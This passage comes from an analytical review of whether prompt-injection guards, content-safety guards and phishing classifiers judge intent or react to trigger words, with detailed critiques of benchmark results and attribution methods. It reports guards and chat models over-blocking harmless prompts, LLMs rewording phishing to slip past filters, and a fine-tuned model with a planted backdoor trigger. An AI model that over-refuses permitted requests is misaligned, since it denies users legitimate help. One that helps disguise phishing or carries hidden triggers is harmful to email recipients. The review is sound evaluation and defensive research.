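If trigger words cause false alarms, sentences with more trigger words should cause more of them. The 2024 results mostly fit this. ProtectAI v2 flagged 23.9% of sentences with one trigger word, 52.2% with two and 54.0% with three. GPT-4o's rates were 4.4%, 14.2% and 21.2%. Lakera Guard's rate fell from 9.7% with one trigger word to 7.1% with two, then rose to 20.4% with three.

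However, the topics also change with the number of trigger words. Everyday questions make up 58 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word but only 19 of those with three, while technical questions rise from 16 to 41. A guard that tends to flag technical subjects would therefore also show a rising rate.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran NotInject on eight content-safety guards, which look for material such as violence, hate speech and sexual content. The table gives the percentage of prompts each guard flagged. The last column covers PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts with unsafe-looking phrases, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Ranges in that column cover models of different sizes.

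| Guard | One trigger word | Two | Three | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77 | 5.31 | 10.62 | 27–72 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 0.88 | 3.54 | 20–32 |
| WildGuard | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 23 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.65 | 7 |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 1.77 | 20 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 5 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2–10 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The researchers take the rising rates as a sign that some guards are more likely to flag a sentence when it contains more trigger words. The evidence is reasonably good for Granite Guardian, which went from 2 flagged sentences to 12. Qwen3Guard went from 0 to 4, which could easily be chance.

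The low rates do not show that these guards can recognize intent. A guard designed to detect violence or hate speech is unlikely to react to words from prompt-injection attacks, so it may pass NotInject even if it can't tell those attacks from harmless text. In the 2024 study, for example, Llama Guard 3 flagged almost none of the NotInject sentences but caught only 16.9% of the attacks in PINT.

PHTest is a more relevant test for such guards because its alarming phrases concern the harms these guards are meant to detect. WildGuard flagged 2.65% of the NotInject sentences that contain three trigger words, but 23% of the PHTest prompts. NemoGuard and Qwen3Guard show similar contrasts. A low false-alarm rate on one vocabulary evidently doesn't rule out a high rate on another.

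LLaDA-Guard is the model that Lek and colleagues built. Most guards read a text and predict the label "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words and measures how well it can fill them in under each label:

score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

It flags the text if the score is above zero. The score is a likelihood ratio like the earlier one for "urgent", but for the whole text and on a logarithmic scale. The researchers argue that such a model has to account for all the words rather than rely on a few suspicious ones. However, a single word could still dominate the score if it were much more probable under one label than the other.

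LLaDA-Guard's score of zero on NotInject is weak evidence for this argument, since ShieldGemma also scored zero with the usual method. The PHTest result is more informative because LLaDA-Guard flagged 12% of the harmless prompts, compared with 23% for WildGuard, while the two had nearly equal scores for detecting harmful content. But they differ in their underlying model and training data, so the scoring method may not be the only cause of the gap.

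### Harmless prompts from real users

Li and Liu acknowledge that NotInject's artificial sentences may not capture the variety of real requests. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) assembled 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security, system prompts and model behaviour. They took 872 from public collections of conversations and instructions and wrote the other 600 themselves. They chose the public prompts by topic, without checking whether any detector flagged them. A second annotator reviewed 200 of the prompts without seeing the original labels and agreed with the first annotator on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases.

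They compared existing detectors with a simple rule that flags any prompt matching a list of phrases and patterns typical of attacks. The table gives the percentage that each flagged of the 1,472 harmless prompts and of the attacks in their main test set.

| Detector | Harmless security-related prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 22.9 | 3.5 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 21.6 | 85.8 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 15.2 | 36.9 |
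| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.0 | 42.0 |
| DeBERTa-PI | 80.4 | 94.4 |

The keyword rule flagged more than a fifth of these harmless prompts and missed over 96% of the attacks. Shire and Kim infer from its false alarms that security vocabulary itself causes over-blocking, but the rule's false positive rate shows only how many of the harmless prompts match its patterns. ProtectAI v2 has nearly the same false positive rate, but it caught far more attacks and may flag different harmless prompts for different reasons.

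Llama Guard's result is also hard to interpret. The annotators checked each prompt for injection but not for otherwise objectionable content. Some of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, so a content-safety guard could have flagged a few of them correctly.

The researchers also trained three detectors of their own. The best, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, had an F1 score of 0.988 on the main test. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. But the model also flagged 31% of the harmless prompts from public collections and 48% of those the researchers had written. In one training run, it gave 32% of all the harmless prompts at least a 90% probability of being an attack, so it made most of its errors with high confidence.

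A simpler detector, which uses only counts of words and word pairs, flagged 46% of the public prompts and 33% of the written ones. For example, it wrongly flagged a request for help writing a system prompt that resists role hijacking, giving it an 85% probability of being an attack.

Shire and Kim then looked for causes other than vocabulary. They marked the public prompts that assign the model a role, ask it to imagine a situation or tell it to run something. The DeBERTa model flagged 59% of these and 25% of the rest. The difference persisted within a single part of one collection (63% and 38%), so the mix of sources doesn't fully explain it. The source also mattered, since the DeBERTa model flagged 37% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, and only 5% of those from Dolly, a set of written instructions.

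Formatting also had a large effect. The researchers made three versions of each of 333 harmless prompts by wrapping it in the JSON data format, padding it with other text, or adding an official-looking prefix. The DeBERTa model flagged 81% of these versions, compared with 38% of the full harmless set in its original form. ProtectAI v2's rate rose from 22% to 45%. The prefix may have added suspicious wording, so the increase may not come from formatting alone.

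These results help explain why removing trigger words had so little effect on some guards. A guard can react to an instruction's form, source or layout without evaluating the user's intent.

A guard's apparent improvement also depends on where the test prompts come from. When Shire and Kim added harmless prompts with security language to the DeBERTa model's training data, its false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. This adds to the doubt about InjecGuard's high NotInject score. *PIDS-Bench* covers prompts to chatbots, but the same problem could affect email. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) warns that a detector may do well on attacks and ordinary text while blocking realistic harmless prompts.

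### Alarming words in harmless questions

*XSTest* (2023) applies a similar test to chat models, which may refuse a harmless question because it resembles a dangerous one. All of its prompts contain safety-related words or phrases, but a human reader can easily tell that the safe ones are harmless. *XSTest* attributes unnecessary refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning oversensitivity to particular words. It suggests, for example, that "killing" may have appeared mostly in unsafe contexts when Meta trained Llama 2 for safety.

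That explanation is plausible, but the safe prompts alone cannot confirm it. A high refusal rate could also come from general caution.

The full set is more useful because it also contains unsafe prompts with alarming words. A filter that checked only for such words would flag every prompt, safe or unsafe. Lek and colleagues measured how well guards separate the two groups using the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100 if a guard ranks every unsafe prompt above every safe one. WildGuard scored 98.9, Qwen3Guard 8B 98.7 and LLaDA-Guard 96.9. These guards must use more than the presence of an alarming word, even though WildGuard and Qwen3Guard also flag many harmless PHTest prompts.

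Training on *XSTest* prompts may have raised some of these scores, since the test has been public since 2023. Li and Liu, for example, included 450 prompts from a copy of it in InjecGuard's training data.

These scores are also weak evidence of how often the chat models of 2026 refuse harmless questions, because guards and chat models fail in different ways. Shire and Kim point out that a user can sometimes get past a chat model's refusal by rephrasing the question, whereas a guard's block keeps the prompt from reaching the model.

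Lek and colleagues also showed guards each *XSTest* prompt from left to right, a tenth at a time, and recorded the estimated probability that it was unsafe. Conventional guards often jumped from a low probability to near certainty when a suspicious phrase appeared. In one example, the phrase "credit card details" largely determined the verdict, and moving it elsewhere in the prompt could reverse that verdict.

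A sudden jump may be reasonable, since a careful reader would also become more suspicious on seeing a request for someone's credit card details. The guard is wrong if the jump stays just as large after the text reveals that the card's owner is fictional. The reversals are better evidence of a shortcut, because moving the phrase changed the verdict while the request stayed essentially the same.

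## Tests that reword phishing and keep its purpose

A paraphrase test changes the wording of a message but not its purpose, so a changed verdict suggests that the wording mattered. The test covers every feature of the wording at once, including cues that aren't on any list of trigger words. Researchers use it on both probes and whole classifiers.

An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret. The classifier may have responded to the sender's intent, but it may also have relied on cues that remained after the rewording, or it may flag every email.

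### What a valid test has to control

A reworded phishing email has to keep its original purpose. If the model rewording it turns a demand for a password into a general reminder about account security, a classifier is right to stop flagging the email. Researchers often check for such changes by converting both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measuring how similar the lists are. But an email that demands a password and one that warns against sending passwords may score as similar because they share most of their subject matter. It is safer for a person to confirm that each version asks for the same action.

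The other evidence in the message should also stay the same. A longer version can contain more cues, and replacing a well-known company with an invented one removes a name that the classifier could check against the rest of the message. But shared details can make the test less informative. If both versions contain the same suspicious link, a classifier may flag both because of it, whatever the text says.

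A tester also needs to know how often verdicts change when the email stays the same. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same email can get different verdicts. Suppose 5% of a model's verdicts change when it classifies the same emails twice, and 12% change after rewording. Rewording then accounts for only about 7 of those 12 percentage points.

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, removed this randomness by having the model always choose the most probable next word. They studied consistency in general, not phishing detection. For each question, they generated k paraphrases and calculated the share that received the most common answer:

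PC@k = (paraphrases that received the most common answer) / k

For a classifier with two labels, this score cannot fall below 50%. A high score also doesn't mean that the answers are right. When Flouro and Chadwick asked a small Qwen model to name the largest planet, using ten different wordings, its most common answer appeared only twice. A compressed version of the model was more consistent, but it gave the same wrong answer, the sun, six times.

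A good test also rewords harmless messages. A test that rewords only phishing can reveal new misses but not new false alarms.

### Early results from 2024

In *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), Afane, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o reword phishing emails, then tested the original and reworded versions on conventional filters and five language models. GPT-4o received only an instruction in one condition, and an instruction with three examples in another. The table shows how many of 400 phishing emails each detector missed. Most of these emails were financial scams offering large sums of money.

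| Detector | Original | Reworded | Reworded with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 4 | 49 | 51 |
| SpamAssassin | 4 | 43 | 60 |
| Proofpoint | 1 | 27 | 24 |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 65 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 28 | 35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 46 | 63 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 10 | 34 | 37 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 19 | 33 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 | 76 | 89 |

These counts are more reliable than the paper's recall figures, which mix counts from the phishing and legitimate emails.

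Every detector missed more phishing after the rewording. When the rewriter had examples, accuracy on phishing and legitimate mail together fell from 97.9% to 92.0% for Gmail and from 99.1% to 94.9% for GPT-4o. The language models had no clear advantage over conventional filters, since Proofpoint missed fewer of the emails reworded with examples than any of the language models did. Losses were larger on a second collection of 600 shorter phishing emails, where Gmail's misses rose from 11 to 117.

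These losses overstate the effect of wording alone. Afane and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to make the emails harder to detect, and it gave them a more legitimate-looking context as well as new words. A careful human reader might also have found some of them less suspicious. The researchers took the majority verdict from three runs to reduce random variation. They did not reword the legitimate emails, so the results do not show whether any detector would have started flagging polished business mail.

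### Agreement between the two verdicts

Accuracy can stay the same even if many individual verdicts change, because new errors and corrections can cancel out. Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025), in *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by comparing the verdicts email by email. Their agreement score is:

R = (1/N) × Σ 1(yᵢ = y′ᵢ)

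N is the number of emails, yᵢ is the verdict on the original email i, and y′ᵢ is the verdict on its reworded version. The indicator function 1 equals one if the verdicts match and zero if they differ, so R is the share of emails whose verdict stayed the same.

Ganiuly and Smaiyl took phishing and legitimate emails from five collections and automatically replaced words with synonyms and changed the punctuation. At a text similarity of 0.8, the most heavily reworded condition, R was 0.84 for GPT-4, 0.79 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for a fine-tuned DeBERTa model. They conclude that DeBERTa relies more on surface wording, while GPT-4 retains the meaning even after large changes.

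But GPT-4 scored only 0.93 on unaltered text. About 7 of the 16 points of disagreement at a similarity of 0.8 are therefore not due to rewording, though the other 9 or so may be. The researchers describe their settings as deterministic, but they ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.2, which allows some randomness. A fair comparison of the three models would subtract each one's disagreement on unaltered text.

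Even random variation does not easily explain the 7 points. GPT-4 averaged 96.6% accuracy, so it misclassified 3.4% of emails. Two runs with that accuracy could disagree on at most 6.8% of emails, and only if no email was misclassified in both. The agreement test may have used a different sample, or the texts in the "unaltered" condition may have differed slightly.

R also does not distinguish misses, which let phishing through, from false alarms, which block honest mail. If GPT-4 was 96.6% accurate on the original emails in this test, changing 16% of its verdicts would have lowered its accuracy to between 80.6% and 87.4%. That would be a serious loss, but R does not show which kind of error would account for it.

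Some of the emails may also not have kept their purpose. The method section requires a similarity of at least 0.9, yet the lowest agreement scores come from emails at 0.8. Some of the changed verdicts could be reasonable responses to changes in meaning.

Ganiuly and Smaiyl combine R with two other measures in a single Trustworthiness Calibration Index:

TCI = 1 − [0.5 × ECE + 0.2 × V + 0.3 × (1 − R)]

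ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. V measures how much the model's F1 score varies over five runs. The published index is 0.954 for GPT-4, 0.948 for Llama and 0.937 for DeBERTa.

The combined index makes the models look more alike than their agreement scores do. DeBERTa's overall R was 0.84, so it changed its verdict on 16% of emails, but because of the weighting, this lowers its index by less than 0.05. The published figures also do not quite match the formula, which gives 0.927 for DeBERTa, not the published 0.937. R is more useful than the combined index for studying keyword reliance.

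### PhishFuzzer and its families of emails

In *Constructing and Benchmarking*, Tóth, Bisztray and Dubniczky (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on phishing, spam and legitimate emails, and on versions of them reworded by several other language models. Claude labelled 66.9% of the originals correctly, and 66.3% to 67.0% of each of the three reworded sets. The researchers took this as evidence that Claude was robust to changes in wording.

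The test was fairly easy to pass. The rewording kept all links, file names, companies and numbers, and the email's emotional tone. Claude could also see the sender and the links, so it could have recognised many phishing emails from those details alone. Accuracy stayed nearly constant, but individual verdicts may still have changed.

In March 2026, the researchers revised the study as *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* and introduced a larger dataset called PhishFuzzer. It has 3,300 seed emails, each grouped with six variants in a family of seven, for 23,100 emails in total. Each family has two variants at each of three lengths, one naming a well-known organisation and the other naming an invented one.

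The revised study counts a family as correct only if a model correctly labels all seven versions as phishing, spam or valid. Given only the text, without the sender and link data that the study also tested, Qwen-2.5-72B got 52.9% of families right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 60.6%.

These scores look low partly because one wrong label out of seven fails the whole family. If a model's errors were independent, getting all seven labels right in 53% of families would require about 91% accuracy on individual labels, and 61% would require about 93%.

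In practice, errors within a family are likely to be related, and a model can fail a family without changing its verdict. For example, a model that labels an advertising email and all six variants "valid" fails the family if the correct label is "spam". The family score therefore mixes sensitivity to wording with ordinary classification errors.

Much of the failure comes from confusion between spam and valid mail. In the 2025 version, for example, Claude's F1 score was 0.94 for phishing, 0.64 for valid mail and 0.21 for spam. Treating phishing and spam as one "unwanted" class raised its accuracy only from 66.9% to 69.5%, so about 92% of its errors must have been between unwanted and valid mail. Tóth and colleagues concluded the opposite, that most errors were between phishing and spam.

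The boundary between spam and valid mail is unclear even to people, since one recipient may welcome an advertisement that annoys another, so a family score of 60.6% does not mean that Gemini missed phishing in the other 39.4% of families. A better measure of keyword reliance would be the share of phishing families in which the verdict changed between versions, whether or not the original verdict was right.

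Qwen was less accurate on the variants than on the seed emails, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0 to 2 points more accurate. This could mean that Gemini depends less on wording, but it may also have had the advantage of a familiar style if a Gemini model wrote the variants. Gemini 2.5 Flash filled in the links and attachments, but the study does not name the model that wrote the text, and the dataset lists the author only as "LLM". The variants might also be easier to classify in general, for example because a language model states an email's purpose more plainly than the original sender did.

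PhishFuzzer deliberately changes length and organisation as well as wording, so a changed verdict could come from something other than wording, such as the loss of a familiar company name. Researchers can partly check for this by comparing variants of the same length that name different kinds of organisation, but the wording also differs within each pair because the model wrote every variant separately.

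Many variants also keep the original type of cue. The first five English-language seed emails are all phishing, and 12 of their 30 variants have "urgent" or "action required" in the subject line. A word filter could flag these 12 without detecting their purpose. In one family, three subject lines contain "urgent" and three do not. Comparing verdicts within such families would isolate the effect of trigger words better than the family score does.

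### Stable verdicts from simple classifiers

There is some evidence that stronger models rely less on exact wording. GPT-4 had a higher agreement score than Llama 3 8B and DeBERTa, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the PhishFuzzer variants than Qwen. These results do not show that the models base their verdicts on intent.

*CyberCane* (2026) trained several classifiers on phishing written by people, then tested them on phishing written by language models and, as a control, on other phishing written by people. All the classifiers had a false positive rate of about 1%, and the table gives their recall in percent.

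| Classifier | Written by people | Written by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Word weights, trained on phishing and legitimate mail | 89.8 | 91.7 |
| Embeddings, trained on phishing and legitimate mail | 91.6 | 92.6 |
| Word similarity to known phishing | 44.0 | 27.2 |
| CyberCane | 87.6 | 87.7 |

The classifier in the first row uses only weighted word frequencies, so it has no information about who is asking for what. Its recall still did not fall, which means enough of the words that distinguish phishing from legitimate mail must have appeared in both kinds of phishing. A language model's recall could be stable for the same reason.

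The third classifier looks for emails whose words resemble those of known phishing, and its recall fell by about 17 points. A classifier that relies on words can therefore give stable or unstable results, depending on which words it uses and what it has learned about legitimate mail. However, the two sets of phishing emails are not matched pairs, so differences in subject may also have affected the results.

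A classifier can also keep catching phishing after it is reworded because it flags so many emails. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* started with phishing emails that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 had all caught, and had GPT-4o reword them. Of the 189 usable versions, Claude missed 24, GPT-4o missed 8 and Grok-3 missed none. In the test, Claude missed one of the original emails and the other two models missed none, so random variation explains very little of the change.

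Grok-3 appears to be the most robust, but it also flagged harmless mail most often. On a separate set of 170 legitimate emails in English, its false positive rate was 24.1%, compared with 10.0% for GPT-4o and 2.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models with more false alarms missed fewer reworded emails. With only three models this could be a coincidence, but adjusting them to the same false positive rate before the test would have made the comparison fairer. Newer models were also not consistently more stable, since Claude Sonnet 4 is more recent than GPT-4o but missed more of the reworded emails.

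### Different rewordings of the same messages

Results also depend on how the tester rewords the messages. In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) reworded the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways. One method let a language model rewrite them fairly freely, another mainly replaced words with synonyms, and the third followed fixed rules. The researchers scored ten detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for results no better than chance.

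| Detector | Synonyms | Free rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Phishing V3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 |

SecureNet and Phishing V3, the best academic and industrial detectors in the study, did much worse on the freely rewritten messages, while SpamAssassin did better. A test that only replaces words with synonyms may therefore make some detectors look more robust than they are, which is a reason for caution about the agreement scores of GPT-4, Llama and DeBERTa.

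Chen and colleagues then compared the freely rewritten messages that SecureNet and Phishing V3 missed with those they caught. Explicit signs of urgency were about 15 to 16 percentage points less common in the missed messages. The gap was larger for references to logins or accounts (36 to 38 points) and for requests to submit information (32 to 39 points). Direct instructions to visit a page showed no significant difference.

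Keyword reliance would produce this pattern, but a request for information, unlike urgent wording, can be part of the intent. If the rewriting removed such a request or made it vague, even a careful reader had less evidence of intent. Chen and colleagues state that the rewriting preserved the phishing intent and the requested action, but they acknowledge that their comparisons show associations, not causes. A stronger test would compare pairs of versions that make the same request and differ only in urgency.

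They also kept the instructions fixed and changed only the language model that wrote the phishing. SecureNet caught 7.4% of the phishing messages from DeepSeek, while a detector called XGBoost caught 87.8%. Yet both had a correlation score of about 0.20, which suggests that XGBoost also flagged a large share of the harmless messages. Its high recall is therefore poor evidence that it could recognise the purpose of DeepSeek's messages.

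### Other languages and text messages

Translation is an extreme form of paraphrase because it replaces nearly every word but is meant to keep the purpose. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* compared models' verdicts on the same emails in English and three other languages. The table gives the percentage of the 170 legitimate emails that each model flagged.

| Model | English | Bangla | Chinese | Hindi |
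|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 12.9 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4 | 30.6 | 17.1 | 24.7 |
| Grok-3 | 24.1 | 44.1 | 44.7 | 41.2 |

Claude flagged 4 legitimate emails in English and 52 in Bangla. A test that reworded only phishing would not have revealed this increase. Reliance on English trigger words cannot explain it, because translation removes most of those words and should have reduced flags.

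The models may understand these languages less well, or they may treat the mix of a foreign language and English company names as suspicious. Awkward machine translation could have had a similar effect, despite the researchers' quality checks. The study provides almost no evidence about missed phishing, since it had only nine phishing emails per language and every model caught eight or nine of them. PhishFuzzer covers 21 languages, which would allow larger comparisons.

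There is less evidence on text-message phishing. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026) reports that researchers had not systematically tested existing detectors on the altered and mixed-language messages that occur in practice. Most detectors assume clean text in a single language. This is a particular problem for mobile money services, which depend on text messages and serve people who speak many languages. The review *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also calls for robustness tests and standard benchmarks. Results from email may not carry over, because a text message contains only a sentence or two and rewording one phrase can change much of the evidence in it.

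## What word attributions, attention maps and probes show

Insertion and paraphrase tests measure how a classifier behaves across many messages, but they don't show which words mattered in a particular email. Attribution methods try to show this by scoring each word. Classifiers that work in very different ways can give "password" the same high score, so the score alone isn't enough to show that a classifier relies on keywords.

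### Shapley values

SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, estimates Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who worked together. For a text classifier, the players are the words and the payoff is the probability of a flag. The Shapley value of a word w is:

φ(w) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {w}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of words in the email, S is a set of words that leaves out w, and v(S) is the flag probability when the input contains only the words in S. The sum covers every S. The last bracket is the change in flag probability from adding w to S. The fraction weights these changes so that the sum equals the average change over all orders of adding the words one at a time.

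Suppose only two words in an email matter, "verify" and "password". The table gives flag probabilities for three invented models.

| Words present | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only one of the two | 0.475 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.425 |

Model A adds the words up, so "verify" raises the probability by 0.425 whether it is added before or after "password". Model B gives a high probability only when both words are present, so "verify" raises it by 0.05 if added first and 0.80 if added second, which averages 0.425. In Model C either word is enough, so "verify" raises the probability by 0.85 if added first and by nothing if added second, and the average is again 0.425. The middle row of the table doesn't affect the result because, if one word alone gives a probability of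 s, its Shapley value is [(s − 0.05) + (0.90 − s)] / 2, and s cancels out.

An analyst who saw only two scores of 0.425 could not tell these models apart. Model C flags every email that mentions a password, including those from honest senders, while Model B ignores the word unless "verify" also appears. Model B may not follow intent either, since it might flag "We will never ask you to verify your password."

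The underlying probabilities do distinguish the three models. The interaction between the words is v(both) − v("verify") − v("password") + v(neither), which is 0 for Model A, 0.75 for Model B and −0.85 for Model C. Deleting one of the two words from the full email would also help distinguish them, since the probability falls to 0.475 in Model A and 0.10 in Model B but stays at 0.90 in Model C. The Model C result could wrongly suggest that the deleted word has no influence.

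### Scoring texts with words missing

An exact Shapley calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the words. An email of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so SHAP software estimates the values from far fewer. LIME deletes random sets of words, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple weighted sum of the words to those outputs.

LIME has the same limitation. If it weights the four versions of the two-word email equally, it gives each word 0.425 in all three models. Its weighted sum matches Model A exactly but is off by about 0.2 on every version for Models B and C, so a poor fit can indicate that the model's output depends on combinations of words. In practice, LIME gives more weight to versions that keep more of the email. This changes the numbers, but LIME still produces only one score per word.

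Both methods also depend on how the model handles text with words missing. "Please verify your password by Friday" might become "verify your by". A classifier trained only on whole emails may respond to such fragments in ways that reveal little about how it classifies normal mail. A third method, *integrated gradients*, avoids deletion. It moves the model's numerical input gradually from a blank baseline to the real text and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way.

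*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effect of changing the input and the model was trained on the kind of altered text used to compute them. Gradient methods fail the first requirement, and ordinary deletion methods fail the second. The definition is strict, because scores computed from fragments of text can still be right. Researchers can check whether they are by testing the methods on models whose shortcuts are already known.

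### Tests with planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, proposed a protocol for testing attribution methods. They inserted artificial marker words into copies of real texts, labeled the copies according to the markers, and trained models on the originals and copies together. These models scored at least 99.7% on new texts with markers, while models trained only on the originals scored 50%, the same as guessing. The first group must therefore have relied on the markers to classify these texts, so a good attribution method should rank the markers above all other words.

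The researchers planted three kinds of rule. The table gives the share of marker words that each method ranked at the top when BERT classified online comments as toxic or harmless.

| Method | One word decides | Two words needed together | Order of two words decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

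LIME was very good at finding a single keyword but often missed one of the words when the rule needed two. Gradient size, which measures how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in a word's numerical representation, did best on BERT. On an LSTM, an older kind of network, it found only about half of the words in the two-word rules, so a method that works on one model may fail on another.

The results also support the concern about damaged text. LIME was less precise on average when it erased words than when it replaced them with a placeholder. A placeholder for unknown words usually worked better than BERT's mask symbol. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the unknown-word placeholder had appeared during BERT's fine-tuning, while the mask symbol had not.

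Even a perfect ranking identifies the words a model uses without showing the rule it applies to them. If the label depends on which of two markers comes first, those two words rank highest whichever order they appear in. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that such scores do not reveal a model's logic or the interactions between words.

Later tests on a newer model gave worse results. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to answer with one fixed character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They made two versions, both of which responded to the trigger every time. One kept its general abilities, scoring 50.8% on a maths test compared with the original model's 49.8%, while the other fell to 8.0%. The table shows how much credit each attribution method gave the trigger relative to the other words. Higher scores are better.

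| Method | Abilities kept | Abilities damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

In the version that still worked normally, every method gave the trigger less than a tenth as much credit as the other words combined, even though the trigger determined the answer. Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, yet they also disagreed widely on the damaged version, so some of the error must come from the estimation rather than the definition of Shapley values. The task was to generate text, which may be harder for these methods than a choice between two labels, so the figures do not apply directly to phishing classifiers.

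Attribution methods can agree with one another and still poorly predict how changing a feature affects a model, so their agreement cannot replace direct tests. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) examined GPT-2 on film reviews. Xie and Al-Moubayed used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of separate features, and trained a small neural network to predict each review's sentiment from 116 of them. SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method ranked these features similarly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. They then changed the features one at a time and measured the effect on GPT-2's output. The attribution scores correlated only weakly with the size of the effects (0.20 to 0.28) and hardly at all with their direction (roughly zero).

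Part of that gap may arise because the scores explained the small network's predictions, while the interventions measured GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". But the result shows that three methods can largely agree and still be a poor guide to what drives a model's output.

### Attributions in phishing classifiers

Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a Mistral model to label emails "spam" or "legit". They trained one version of each model only on Enron mail and the other on a mix of Enron mail, the SpamAssassin collection and newer phishing emails. On test data from the mix, Gemma had an F1 score of 0.913, compared with 0.838 for Mistral and 0.665 for Llama.

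The researchers then used SHAP to examine individual classifications by the Gemma model trained on the mix. The model had labelled a newsletter from SearchSecurity, a trade publication, as legitimate when the correct label was supposedly "spam". The words "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the classification towards "legitimate" and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". Bobe and colleagues conclude that Gemma had learned to equate a formal, professional style with legitimacy, and that this rule directly caused its misses.

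The scores fit that conclusion but do not establish it, because SHAP scores individual words and a professional style is a property of the whole text. A better test would compare the model's classifications of the same message written in a formal and a casual style. The researchers also blame training data that is too narrow in style, but this Gemma model had been trained on all three collections.

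The newsletter is a questionable example of a miss, because a newsletter with sponsors may be unwanted without being meant to harm anyone. If the classifier is supposed to judge intent, "legitimate" could well be the right answer.

SHAP also highlighted familiar words in two scams that Gemma recognised even though the data wrongly labelled them "legitimate". The words were "MONEY" and "Opportunity" in a marketing scheme, and "transaction" and "confidence" in a "Nigerian prince" letter. Bobe and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has the knowledge it needs to detect spam, but a model that only added up scam words would produce the same pattern. The paper presents SHAP charts for only three emails, including these two, and the researchers describe their analysis as a snapshot.

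Because of the two scams, they looked for more incorrect labels. They ran the same Gemma model over the data and counted every email for which it predicted a different label with more than 91% confidence.

| Collection | Emails checked | Possible wrong labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 3,002 | 19 | 0.6% |
| Newer phishing | 18,634 | 4,038 | 21.7% |
| Enron | 33,107 | 5,777 | 17.4% |
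| Total | 54,743 | 9,834 | 18.0% |

This audit is circular. If Gemma wrongly flags honest emails because they mention money, the audit counts those false alarms as errors in the data, and the model looks better than it is. Bobe and colleagues acknowledge that people would need to check the flagged emails.

The totals are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The audit counted only confident disagreements, yet its 18% rate is more than double the 8.7% of labels that Gemma disagreed with in the mixed test data. The researchers say that the flagged emails were labeled "legitimate" and that Gemma called them spam, but more than 4,000 of these emails come from a collection that, by their own description, contains only phishing. The two scams show that some labels are wrong, but 18% is not a reliable estimate of how many.

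Sajad U P (2025), in *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, and reached 98.1% accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, the model flagged a genuine alert about a new sign-in as phishing, with a probability of 0.59. The email tells the recipient to secure the account in the official app if they don't recognise the activity.

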